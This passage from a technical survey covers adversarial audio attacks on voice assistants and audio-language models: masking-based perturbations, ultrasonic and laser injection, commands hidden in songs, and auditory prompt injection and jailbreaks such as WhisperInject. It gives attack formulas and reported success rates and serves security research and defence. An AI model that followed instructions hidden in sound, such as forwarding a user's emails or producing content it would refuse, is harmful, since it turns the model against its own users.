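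Both teams told listeners that the recordings might contain distorted speech and asked for a best guess, which can prompt people to hear speech. Carlini and colleagues checked how much this mattered by placing a white-box command between two phrases spoken by a person and letting listeners decide what to transcribe. Only 24% tried to transcribe the command, so most people apparently didn't take it for speech. A phone's owner would hear the command only once and without warning, which should make it harder to understand, but the owner may also know the wake phrase very well.

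### Masked by louder sound

People can't hear everything a microphone records. Even in silence, a tone has to exceed a certain threshold before anyone hears it. This threshold is lowest between about 2,000 and 5,000 hertz and rises steeply towards both ends of the hearing range. A loud sound raises the threshold for other sounds at nearby frequencies. For example, a loud tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a much quieter one at 1,100 hertz, but not one at 5,000. This effect, called masking, continues for a fraction of a second after the loud sound stops.

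Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, describe how to calculate which added sounds a recording will mask. A program cuts the recording into short windows, measures the energy at each frequency, and finds the peaks that dominate. It then estimates how much each peak masks neighbouring frequencies, and combines these estimates with the quietest level people can hear in silence. The result is the masking threshold θ(k), the loudest an added sound at frequency k can be in that window without people hearing it. MP3 compression uses such thresholds to decide which parts of a recording to discard.

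An attacker can use hearing thresholds to decide where to put a perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) does this in a white-box attack on Kaldi, with audio files fed directly to the system. At each step, the program shrinks the gradient-based change at each frequency according to how much room remains below the threshold, and blocks it where there is none.

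Keeping the changes strictly below the hearing threshold made the attack much harder, so the team also let them exceed it by a set number of decibels. The table gives results for 72 speech recordings after 500 rounds of optimisation. A lower word error rate means a more successful attack. The rate can exceed 100% when the recogniser returns many extra words. The last column gives the team's measure of audible change, the average excess over the threshold.

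| Excess allowed | Word error rate | Audible change |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Even the strictest setting leaves some audible change, because altering one frequency also affects its neighbours. The attack can still succeed in individual cases at that setting. With up to 5,000 rounds and fewer speech sounds hidden per second, it failed in only 2 to 9 of every 100 attempts, depending on the setting and the carrier. Music hid the changes better than speech at every setting.

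Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote the masking threshold into the loss itself. With x as the carrier, d as the perturbation and l as the attacker's sentence, they minimised

loss(x + d, l) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels costs nothing there and one of 46 costs 6. The program first looked for a small perturbation that worked. It then dropped the limit on size and penalised only what rose above the threshold, increasing α when the attack succeeded and reducing it when the attack kept failing. Against Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, the attack reached every full sentence the team chose, but only as a file.

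Qin and colleagues made separate versions for playback, using expectation over transformation with simulated rooms. These versions had to be louder and were easier to hear, and the team tested them only in simulation.

Playback creates another difficulty because a masking threshold is valid only for a particular balance of sounds at a particular volume. Szurley and Kolter point out that loudness depends on the room and the equipment, so the calculation must assume a standard level. Echoes may also weaken the carrier at a frequency where it was meant to mask the perturbation. Schönherr and colleagues' later attack in real rooms could also use hearing thresholds, but these do not guarantee that listeners in the room will hear nothing.

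### Removing what people cannot hear

A speech recogniser has little need for the parts of a sound that people can't hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues found that compressing their adversarial files as MP3s damaged the attacker's sentence but did not restore the original one. They expected training a recogniser on MP3 files to only move its weaknesses into the audible part of the sound. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr and colleagues suggested using only the perceptible part for recognition.

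Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built such a recogniser from Kaldi. For each window n and frequency k, it compares the level of the sound, S(n, k), with the hearing threshold H(n, k):

keep the sound if S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ, and otherwise set it to zero.

A higher Φ removes more of the sound. A second filter keeps only the frequencies that matter for speech, roughly 300 to 5,000 hertz. The team trained the recogniser on the filtered sound so that it learned to work without the missing parts.

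The researchers then attacked the filtered version of Kaldi themselves, with full knowledge of the filters and no limit on how loud the perturbation could be. The attacks still worked, but added 24.33 decibels of noise on average. In a test with 355 listeners, people could easily tell these recordings from clean ones and from attacks on the unmodified Kaldi. With very aggressive filtering, they found no working adversarial examples, but the recogniser also became worse at transcribing ordinary speech.

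Eisenhofer and colleagues try to make sure that people can hear an attack, rather than prevent every attack, because an attacker can always just play the spoken command. This only helps if someone is there to react. The filter also does little against commands that sound like noise, because their energy is already audible. It doesn't stop ultrasonic commands either, which the microphone converts to audible frequencies before any software can examine them.

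### Ultrasound

Ultrasonic attacks are a form of signal injection. The attacker plays a steady tone above 20,000 hertz, roughly the limit of human hearing, and varies its strength to follow the command. If m(t) is the command, scaled to stay between −1 and 1, and f is the frequency of the tone, the loudspeaker plays

v(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

This is amplitude modulation, the method that AM radio uses. As long as f is high enough, all the frequencies in v are too high for people to hear. If the microphone were perfectly linear, its output would contain the same high frequencies and nothing else, and the device would filter them out. But real microphone circuits are slightly non-linear, so their output also contains a small amount of the square of the input:

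output = a · v(t) + b · v(t)².

Since cos²(z) = ½ + ½ cos(2z), the square is

v(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft).

The last part lies around twice the frequency of the tone, and the device's filter removes it. Multiplying out the first part gives ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)². The constant ½ makes no sound. What remains is

b · (m(t) + ½m(t)²),

which is the command itself with some distortion. For example, suppose the attacker uses a 30,000-hertz tone to carry a 1,000-hertz tone at half strength. The air then contains only 29,000, 30,000 and 31,000 hertz. The microphone produces a tone at 1,000 hertz, and another at 2,000 hertz that is an eighth as strong.

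In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) used this effect to send inaudible commands to assistants such as Siri and Google Now. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) report high success rates against an Android phone and an Amazon Echo at two to three metres.

The square also limits the range. When the distance doubles, the amplitude of the ultrasound falls to about half, and that of the command recovered from it falls to about a quarter. That is a loss of 12 decibels, compared with 6 for ordinary speech, and air also absorbs ultrasound faster. An attacker can't simply turn up the volume, because the loudspeaker is slightly non-linear too and would begin to play the command audibly. The attack needs a loudspeaker that can play strong ultrasound, and obstacles block ultrasound more than they block speech. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues add that attackers have to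 adapt the signal to the microphone, so it may not work on another microphone model.

Abdullah and colleagues write that a device can easily filter out ultrasound. This is true only if the filter comes before the non-linear part of the circuit, which shifts the command to ordinary speech frequencies. The most direct remedy is therefore a microphone that responds less to ultrasound.

Software can look for traces of the attack instead. The leftover term ½m(t)² contains a component that follows the loudness of the command at frequencies too low for a human voice. A device with several microphones can also compare their signals, because ultrasound weakens differently from speech as it travels across the device.

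### Laser light

Light can also carry a command to a microphone. In the *Light Commands* attack, announced in 2019 and published in 2020, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the laser's brightness to match the sound wave of a spoken command. The microphone responded to the light as if it were sound. The team controlled voice assistants from up to 110 metres away, and from another building through a window.

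Light travels much farther than ultrasound without losing strength, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone and must aim precisely. Long distances also require a lens to focus the beam. A cover that blocks light but lets sound through can protect the microphone. On a device with several microphones, a narrow beam may hit only one, while sound from across a room reaches all of them, so software can check whether they all received the command.

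### Sound below the range of hearing

In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a signal between 5 and 20 hertz, at the lower limit of human hearing or below it, to recordings. They tested six audio-language models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google. The signal makes the models worse at their task but doesn't contain a command. Accuracy in answering questions about speech, music and other sounds fell by 11 to 15 percentage points. The largest drop was in recognising emotions, where one model's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. The team had computed the signal on one model and used it unchanged on the others.

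The researchers simulated what a microphone would receive, and set the signal's strength at that point, instead of testing the attack through real microphones. To argue that a physical attack is feasible, they cite earlier measurements in which small microphones picked up such low frequencies, though those in phones did so weakly and with distortion. They acknowledge that an ordinary phone or laptop loudspeaker may be unable to produce a strong enough signal.

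The same problem affects their evidence that people can't hear the signal. The team asked 112 students to rate the noise in recordings from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). Recordings with the signal averaged 1.33, and clean ones 1.17. But the students listened through headphones or ordinary loudspeakers, which reproduce the signal's low frequencies poorly, so they may have received much less of it than the models did. The test doesn't show what people would notice near a source strong enough to attack a device across a room.

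In the question-answering tests, the signal was also not significantly more harmful than ordinary noise of the same energy. If it works physically, its advantage would be that people don't hear it.

### Measuring how well a command is hidden

The signal-to-noise ratio is easy to calculate, but it treats all frequencies alike. Szurley and Kolter attacked the same 100 recordings with and without accounting for masking, and every attack succeeded when the recognizer received it as a file. Accounting for masking lowered the ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels, so the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much power. Yet sound quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on PESQ, an automatic score from 0.5 to 4.5 that predicts how good speech would sound to a person. More of the perturbation lay where the carrier masked it. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean a better-hidden attack, even before a room changes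 the ratio as the sound travels from loudspeaker to microphone.

Common mathematical distances between the original and altered recordings don't account for human hearing. One is the largest change to any sample, and limiting it tends to spread faint noise over the whole recording. Another is the total energy of the changes, and limiting it allows stronger changes in a few places. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues' measure of audible change does account for hearing, but it depends on a model of an average listener.

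These numbers don't matter for a command that people hear as noise, because the attacker isn't trying to stay close to an original recording. Such a command is hidden if people can't understand the words. Vaidya and colleagues measured understanding with an edit distance, the number of speech sounds that someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct a transcript. Carlini and colleagues had four members of their team judge whether each transcript had the same meaning as the command. By their method, a listener who wrote "activate airplane functionality" would count as having understood "turn on airplane mode", although many of the sounds differ.

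Listening tests also depend on what they ask people to do.

| Study | Task for listeners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | Give a "best guess to what is being said" | Median transcript of distorted "OK Google" had as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds |
| Carlini and colleagues | Give a best guess, as above | 22% to 94% understood the black-box commands, under 1% the white-box ones |
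| Carlini and colleagues | Transcribe a recording with a white-box command between two spoken phrases | 24% tried to transcribe the command |
| Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues | Type all the words in a recording | Word error rate of 12.59% for original speech and 12.61% for altered speech |
| Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues | Rate sound quality from 0 to 100 against the original | Listeners usually rated the original higher |
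| Zhang and colleagues | Rate how noticeable the noise is from 1 to 7 | 1.33 with the signal, 1.17 without |

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues ran two listening tests of the same attack and found that the hidden command was unintelligible but the perturbation was often audible. In the first test, 22 people listened through headphones in a soundproof room. They understood the original sentences just as well after the attack, and none of them made out the hidden command. In the second, the team kept the ratings of 27 people who could compare each altered recording with the original, and they could usually hear a difference. Outside a laboratory, people would rarely have the original for comparison, so the second test is stricter than most real situations.

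Everyone in these tests was listening on purpose, and many could replay the recordings. Vaidya et al. and Carlini et al. argue that a real victim would therefore understand less than their listeners did. That is likely, but a victim who hears a strange noise and then sees their phone light up may cancel the command without having understood a word of it.

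## Commands hidden in music

Few people listen to background music for strange sounds as closely as listeners in a test do, so an attacker who hides a command in a song can change the song audibly, as long as people take the result for ordinary music or a poor recording. Since 2018, several teams have attacked open-source recognisers and commercial assistants with such songs. Some report that every command worked, but they counted successes under very different conditions, and many of their listeners noticed something wrong with the sound.

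### Why music makes a good carrier

People choose to play music, often for hours and loud enough to fill a room, and they hear it through radio, streaming services and online videos. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) chose songs as carriers in *CommanderSong* partly because one recording could reach many devices while the attacker stayed far away from all of them. A short spoken command lasts only about two seconds, so an attacker can put it into the same song several times and needs only one of the copies to work.

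Music also fills many frequencies at once with voices, drums and instruments, so more of a perturbation falls below the masking threshold, the level under which louder sounds make it inaudible. Songs already contain plenty of odd noises, so a listener has little reason to suspect another.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that some sounds in a song combine with the perturbation to form the speech sounds of the command. When they subtracted the original song from a working adversarial song and tried the attack with only the difference, it failed. The attack worked when they used silence as the carrier, but the result sounded much like the spoken command. If they are right about the song's role, the perturbation alone doesn't contain the whole command, which may be one reason people fail to hear it.

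### Matching a recogniser's internal states

The attacks share a basic method, which adapts the sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised for images. The attacker chooses a song x as the carrier and has a speech synthesiser read out the command. A program then searches for a perturbation d that minimises

mismatch(x + d, command) + λ · size(d).

A small λ produces a stronger perturbation, which is more likely to work but easier to hear. The attacks differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch between the altered song and the command, which depends on what the attacker knows about the recogniser.

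Yuan and colleagues made a white-box attack on Kaldi, so they could use its internal calculations. Like Apple's wake-word detector, Kaldi compares each frame of sound with states that represent parts of speech sounds, but it has thousands of them. The word "Echo" has three speech sounds, and each corresponds to a characteristic sequence of states. The team ran the spoken command through Kaldi and noted the most probable state in every frame. This gave a target sequence, b. If g(x) is the sequence that Kaldi computes for a song x, the attack minimises

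‖g(x + d) − b‖₁, with no value of d larger than a limit l.

The expression adds up the frame-by-frame differences between the two sequences. Once the sequences match closely enough, the rest of Kaldi turns the states into the words of the command, as it would for real speech. Like Carlini and colleagues, the team also shortened the speech sounds. They removed repeated frames from the target sequence, so the song needed fewer changes.

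"CommanderSong" combined 12 commands with 26 songs to make more than 200 adversarial songs. When Kaldi received these songs as audio files, it transcribed every word of every command. The perturbation had at most about 4% of the song's power.

Playing the songs through a loudspeaker required a far stronger perturbation, with about 70% of the song's power. The team added random noise during the optimisation to prepare for playback, but did not simulate echoes. They tested two commands with three loudspeakers in a large meeting room, recorded the sound with an iPhone 1.5 metres away, and gave the recordings to Kaldi. They reported success rates from 60% to 96%.

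These rates are the share of words transcribed correctly, not the share of complete commands. One of the commands, "Echo, ask Capital One to make a credit card payment", has ten words. Its best result was 90%, which could mean that every transcript had one wrong word. The test also involved no voice assistant, so nothing could have carried out a command.

In two smaller experiments, Yuan and colleagues tested how such a song might spread. They put the command "open the door" into a video of the kind people upload to YouTube, and also broadcast it to an ordinary radio with a small transmitter. In both cases, a dictation app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, running on a phone near the loudspeaker or radio, typed "open the door". The attack on this app was black-box, since the team had built the song using Kaldi. But the app only transcribes speech, and another command, "airplane mode on",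 never worked on it.

### Reaching commercial assistants

Most commercial assistants proved harder to attack. Several of the same researchers later played songs made with the 2018 method to devices from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A few songs woke Google's assistant, but none of the eight commands worked, though each was played ten times. In response, the team built a new black-box attack using two surrogate models, described in *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020).

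One surrogate was a large public Kaldi model trained on a great deal of general speech. The other was a small model that the team trained to imitate the target on ten commands. To get training data for the small model, they synthesised versions of the commands with different speeds and added noise, and sent them to the target company's online transcription service in about 1,500 queries. They kept the versions that the service transcribed correctly and with high confidence, and added some public speech recordings.

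The program optimised a song on the large model, then adjusted it further on the small one. If the song still didn't work, the program returned it to the large model for another round. It checked some versions against the online service along the way. Chen and colleagues explain that different recognisers have enough in common for the large model to get a song close to working, while the small one adapts it to the target's peculiarities.

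Neither model was enough alone. The large model produced working songs for 10 of 40 commands on four devices. In a separate test, the team trained a small model with about 5,100 queries, more than three times as many as usual. This model produced a working song for one of four commands on Google's online service and none on the Google Home speaker.

The combination worked for 39 of the 40 commands. To count as a success, a song had to make the device carry out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. This test is lenient, since a song with a 10% chance of working on each independent play would pass it 82% of the time. The team also recorded how many of 30 plays worked for each successful command, which is a better measure of reliability.

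| Device | Commands that worked | Share of plays that worked, for those commands |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant on a phone | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Google Home | 9 of 10 | 69% |
| Microsoft Cortana on a phone | 10 of 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 59% |

Across the 39 commands, 54% of plays succeeded. Successes per command ranged from 4 in 30 plays (setting an alarm) to 30 in 30 (asking about the weather).

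The test was realistic in that the songs had to wake the devices, so each contained the wake word as well as the command. The songs played at 65 to 75 decibels, roughly the range from conversation to music in a living room. But the loudspeaker was usually within half a metre of the device, and the team reported success at up to two metres only for the Echo.

The team also compared the attack with mixing a spoken command into the song. When the command was loud enough for the mixture to work about as often as the adversarial songs, 43% of listeners could recognise more than half of its words after one hearing, compared with none for the adversarial songs. When the command was as quiet as the perturbation, seven of the eight mixtures never worked, so the optimisation did more than hide a quiet voice under music.

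Adversarial songs can stop working when a company changes its software. In January 2019, seven of the team's songs worked on Apple's Siri once a user had opened it. By July, they had stopped working. Seven of eight songs mixed with an ordinary spoken command also failed, so the team suspected that Apple had made Siri ignore speech accompanied by music.

### Doing without scores or queries

The training data for *Devil's Whisper* depended on confidence scores, which some online services never return and the others can easily hide. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to attack without these scores.

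Their attack, Occam, uses only the speech service's final transcript. It generates many variants of a recording, checks which ones the service transcribes as the command, and uses the better ones to choose the next variants. A recording may have nearly 100,000 values, too many to search together, so the program divides them into groups and improves one group at a time. Occam succeeded every time on speech services from five companies, including Google and Microsoft, but only when the recordings were submitted as files rather than played aloud, and only after about 30,000 queries. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that needing so many queries makes such attacks impractical, partly because a service can easily detect a long series of similar recordings.

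The other attack, NI-Occam, needs no contact with the target. Using gradients from a model the attacker controls, it recreates in the song the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition. The team played the resulting audio to five assistants, including Siri, Google Assistant and Amazon Echo, and reported an average success rate of 52%.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KENKU*, left the neural network out of the optimisation altogether. Their program makes the acoustic features of the song resemble those of the spoken command, y, by minimising

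‖MFCC(x + d) − MFCC(y)‖ + λ · ‖d‖.

MFCC stands for mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the energies in the mel frequency bands. The double bars measure overall size. Since many recognisers start from similar features, a song that works on one has a good chance of working on another. The calculation takes about 30 seconds per song, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for the earlier attacks. The team queried the target only to find a suitable λ and check the results.

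When submitted as audio files, the songs worked for all ten commands on each of five online services, and for an average of 98.67% of a larger set of 60 commands. The results were much worse when the team played the 60 commands aloud from a laptop to an iPhone on the same desk.

| Distance | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 67% | 62% | 38% | 56% |
| 30 cm | 53% | 46% | 30% | 43% |
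| 50 cm | 25% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| 100 cm | 17% | 15% | 8% | 13% |

A command counted as successful if it worked within three plays. If every command had the same chance of working on each play, the average success rates would imply a chance of about 24% per play at 10 centimetres and 5% at one metre. The researchers also opened each assistant by pressing a button, so the songs did not have to trigger a wake-word detector. But they used the same λ for all 60 commands, and an attacker who adjusted it for each command might succeed more often.

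Wu and colleagues tested their own songs and the earlier attacks under the same conditions, with ten commands and a distance of 30 centimetres. Their songs worked 50% of the time, the *Devil's Whisper* songs 40% and the NI-Occam songs 27%. Zheng and colleagues had reported about twice that rate for NI-Occam. Wu and colleagues suggest that the companies may have strengthened their products since then, or that different loudspeakers and microphones explain the difference.

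Companies disagree about how serious such attacks are. *EvilHarmony* demonstrates an attack that hides a command in a recording of two people debating. The researchers reported their findings to the companies affected. Google rated the impact as high and paid them $5,000, while Microsoft rated the severity as low.

Matching features also helps songs survive processing that removes other perturbations. MP3 compression reduced the success rate of the *Devil's Whisper* songs on the five online services from 70% to 46%, but it reduced KENKU's only from 100% to 96%. The most effective of the four defences the team tried transforms the sound and checks whether the transcript changes, but 64% of the KENKU commands still got through. The attack has to preserve the features that recognisers need for ordinary speech, so a filter that destroyed them would also damage real commands.

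### Music that blocks the wake word

Music can also interfere with an assistant without containing a command. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) composed guitar-like music that keeps an Amazon device from detecting the word "Alexa" while it plays. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the device unavailable instead of taking control of it.

The team chose the wake-word detector because it is a small model on the device, and Amazon updates it less often than the large recogniser on its servers. They built a surrogate from Amazon's published descriptions of the detector. A program then generated notes and adjusted their pitch and volume until the surrogate missed the wake word. It used simulated rooms to prepare the music for playback. The attacker doesn't need to alter an existing song, so the music can be plainly audible.

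Played to a real Alexa device, the music reduced the F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0%. This score combines precision P, the share of detections that were correct, with recall R, the share of wake words that the device detected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the device made no false detections, a score of 11.0% would mean it detected only about 6% of the wake words, compared with 86% before. Ordinary music at the same volume interfered less, so loudness alone does not explain the effect.

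Blocking a word is much easier than inserting one, because a blocking attack succeeds whenever the device fails to detect "Alexa". Li and colleagues also tried several earlier attacks on speech recognition against Alexa and Siri, but the assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. Jamming a device is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could give it commands.

### Heard but not noticed

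Researchers who hide commands in music have usually tried to make the perturbation as faint as possible. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that an attacker's goal should instead be a recording that seems normal to whoever might intervene, because even a perturbation designed to be imperceptible may attract attention.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an attack based on a similar idea in *Hearing Without Noticing?*, presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. They point out that people can hear a sound without paying attention to it. Their attack therefore chooses music to suit the command and then shapes the perturbation so that nothing in it stands out.

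A program selects the music by calculating the masking thresholds of many song segments and comparing them with the frequencies of the spoken command. Suppose a command needs 50 decibels around 500 hertz and 40 decibels around 2,000 hertz. A piano passage that masks up to 45 decibels at the lower frequency and 20 at the higher one would leave 5 and 20 decibels exposed. An electronic passage that masks up to 48 and 42 decibels would leave only 2 decibels exposed at the lower frequency and none at the higher one, so the program would choose it.

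Xu, Wei and colleagues say that sparse music such as soft piano makes even small perturbations obvious, while dense electronic music hides larger ones. Earlier evidence is mixed. In the 2018 tests with files, 15% of listeners noticed something abnormal in soft songs and 28% in rock songs, the opposite of the expected pattern. But Chen and colleagues rejected four of five soft songs as too noticeable, and only one of five popular songs. Genre is a rough guide at best, which is a reason to compare each segment with the particular command.

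Choosing music for how well it masks a command also has precedents. Chen and colleagues noticed that the best carriers had similar spectra and suggested a more systematic search. *Disappeared Command* (2022) describes an attack based on sound masking.

The optimisation then minimises an acoustic loss, which makes the song match the command, together with an "attention-dilution" loss, which penalises sharp irregularities. The perturbations (0, 0, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) show why the second loss helps. Both have an energy of 16, so they have the same signal-to-noise ratio in a given song. But the first has a peak twice as high, which people may hear as a click, while the second is more like steady background noise. A limit on total energy would treat them alike, but a penalty on peaks favours the second.

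The team reports a 100% success rate both with files on five commercial speech recognition services and over the air on Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and ByteDance's Doubao. In the over-the-air comparison, KENKU also reached 100% and Occam reached 77.78%. The new attack's advantage over KENKU is therefore how it sounds. *Hearing Without Noticing?* reports that 55.6% of 200 participants took the physical adversarial examples for benign audio, an improvement of over 20% on existing methods. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with over 43% for a baseline that the conference slides do not name.

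The 100% for KENKU is hard to reconcile with its creators' own results. In their test with 60 commands, the songs worked on Alexa 38% of the time at 10 centimetres and 8% at one metre. The assistants may have become easier to attack since 2023, or the new test may have used easier commands, shorter distances, more attempts or better equipment. The slides do not show which explanation is right, since they omit the number of commands, the distance, the loudness, the room and whether the assistants were already awake.

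Occam's success rate of 77.78% suggests a small test, since it corresponds to 7 successes out of 9, 14 out of 18, or another multiple. Three commands on each of the three assistants would give nine trials. If the new attack succeeded in all nine, its true success rate could still be as low as about 72%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With so few trials, the difference between 7 and 9 successes could also be due to chance.

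The slides also overstate how often people understood the commands in earlier songs. They report that 46% of participants in the KENKU study could identify the hidden commands, but that figure is for the study's other type of attack, which turns a command into noise without any music. With songs, only 1.6% recognised the command after one hearing. The newer attack may well make songs sound more normal, but very few people could make out the commands in the earlier ones.

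### What a perfect success rate leaves out

The table lists the results each team reported for its own attack. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Success with files | Success over the air | Listeners' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 2018 | White-box | 100% of words | 60% to 96% of words, in phone recordings | Abnormal: 15% to 28% (files), 65% (over-the-air versions) |
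| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Black-box, about 1,500 queries per service | 100% of commands on most services | 39 of 40 commands, at least twice in 30 plays | Normal music: 17.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | Black-box, about 30,000 queries for files and none over the air | 100% | 52% | 6.4% of the over-the-air examples recognised as commands after one hearing |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Black-box, few queries | 98.67% of 60 commands | 56% at 10 cm, 13% at 1 m, within three plays | Normal music: 44% |
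| Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Black-box | 100% | 100% | Benign audio: 55.6% |

The conditions of the over-the-air tests differed just as much.

| Test | Commands | Distance | Loudness | Room | Device already awake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 | 1.5 m | Not reported | Meeting room, 128 m² | No assistant involved |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 per device | 5 to 50 cm, up to 2 m for the Echo | 65 to 75 dB | Meeting rooms, 12 and 20 m² | No, except in the Siri test |
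| Wu and colleagues | 10, then 60 | 10 cm to 1 m | Laptop at 75% volume | Quiet room, 10 m² | Yes |

Wu and colleagues followed Zheng and colleagues in opening the assistants by hand and playing the audio up to three times, so the 52% success rate for NI-Occam has the same limitations.

A success rate of 100% does not measure how well a command is hidden. Chen and colleagues also played ordinary spoken commands to their four devices, and every command worked ten times out of ten, although anyone in the room would have understood it. The attacker can choose how strong to make the perturbation, anywhere between an unaltered song and an undisguised voice. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a smaller λ produced more successes and a louder perturbation. A team can therefore raise the success rate to 100% by making the perturbation stronger, but more people will notice it.

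The success rate also depends on how successes are counted. A command may count as successful if any of several candidate songs works on any of several plays. With ten candidates, three plays each and a 10% chance per play, at least one play would work 96% of the time. The success rate then describes the best result of many attempts, while the listening test measures how a chosen recording sounds.

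People may notice that a song sounds odd without suspecting that it contains a command. Wu and colleagues' test is particularly informative because they asked 50 people about each recording and included ordinary songs for comparison.

| Recording | Normal | Noisy | Someone talking | Command recognised after one hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary songs | 83.2% | 15.4% | 1.4% | No command |
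| Wu and colleagues | 44.0% | 39.6% | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13.8% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, NI-Occam | 18.8% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 0.2% |

Even ordinary songs seemed abnormal to about one listener in six, so no attack could be expected to score 100% on this question. The KENKU songs sounded the most normal of the three attacks, but listeners also most often thought they heard someone talking in them. This may be because the attack copies the features of a spoken voice.

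Many listeners blame the equipment for the noise they hear. In the 2018 study, about 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the over-the-air versions. About 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or a radio, only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself, and nobody identified a word of the commands. Participants in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) described the music as "a bit fuzzy" or compared it to a bad Skype connection. The researchers told them to listen for a hidden phrase and gave them a list to choose from, but for five of the six recordings, only one or two of the 25 listeners chose the right phrase.

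However, several people may hear the song in a home or office. The results from Xu, Wei and colleagues suggest that each person has a 44.4% chance of finding a song abnormal and a 10.37% chance of detecting speech in it. If three people listen and judge independently, the chance that at least one finds the song abnormal is 83%, and the chance that at least one detects speech is 28%.

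## Instructions hidden in sound for audio-language models

An attacker who hides a command in a song must make the speech recogniser produce an exact transcript, such as "open the door", and the voice assistant must have a function that carries out that command. Audio-language models take sound as input directly and write a reply, so an attacker can try to control the reply instead. The reply might be a false statement, a link to a fraudulent website, or a line of code that sends an email.

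### Sound as material and as instruction

People use audio-language models both to analyse recordings and to hold conversations. In a voice chat, the user's speech is the request, but when someone uploads a recording and asks which language the speaker is using, the speech is only material to analyse. In both cases, the model processes the speech in much the same way. It converts sound into lists of numbers like those that represent pieces of text, and processes everything as one sequence. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts the user meant as instructions.

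Text models have the same weakness. If someone asks a model to summarise a web page that contains the sentence "forward the user's emails to this address", the model may forward them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In auditory prompt injection, a third party's instruction arrives as sound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several routes. A user may upload a song that an attacker has altered, an attacker may join an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing, or an automated agent may open audio files from messages and web pages. The possible harm depends largely on which tools the model can call, such as web search, file download or email.

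Most earlier attacks on these models were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules, for example by giving dangerous instructions. A jailbreaker controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack, whereas a third party controls only the sound, doesn't know what the user will ask, and has to keep the user from noticing. An injected reply may also comply with every safety rule. For example, an attacker could make the model useless by having it answer every request with "I can't help with that."

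WhisperInject, an attack described in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), has features of both jailbreaking and prompt injection. It adds a perturbation to a recording of a synthetic voice asking something harmless, such as "How's the weather today?" Like a jailbreak, the perturbation makes the model reply with content that it would normally refuse to produce. As in prompt injection, a third party could send the recording to someone else, who would hear only the harmless question.

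The attack first searches for a harmful answer that the target model can produce, then computes a perturbation that leads to that answer. Averaged over five open models, it succeeded in 46% to 75% of attempts on one set of harmful goals and 71% to 81% on another, depending on which of three automatic methods was used to judge the same replies.

Five listeners who had not been told what to expect identified the words in all 66 recordings they heard. However, the recordings contained only two phrases, which the listeners may have learned during the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the distortion may be noticeable. The researchers supplied the audio as files and had full knowledge of each model. They measured only harmful text, so the results don't show whether the attack could trigger a tool.

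### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate auditory prompt injection, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They targeted PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images and sounds as well as text. Adding a spoken instruction to a recording did not work. It was also impractical to alter the sound until the model represented it by the same numbers as a written instruction, because different networks process sound and text, and PandaGPT reduces a whole recording to a list of numbers no longer than the one for a single piece of text.

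The team succeeded by optimising the reply. If q is the user's request, x the recording, d the perturbation and y the reply that the attacker wants, the program minimises

loss(model(q, x + d), y).

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each successive piece of y. The attacker can't see q, so the team used a plausible guess, "Can you describe this sound?"

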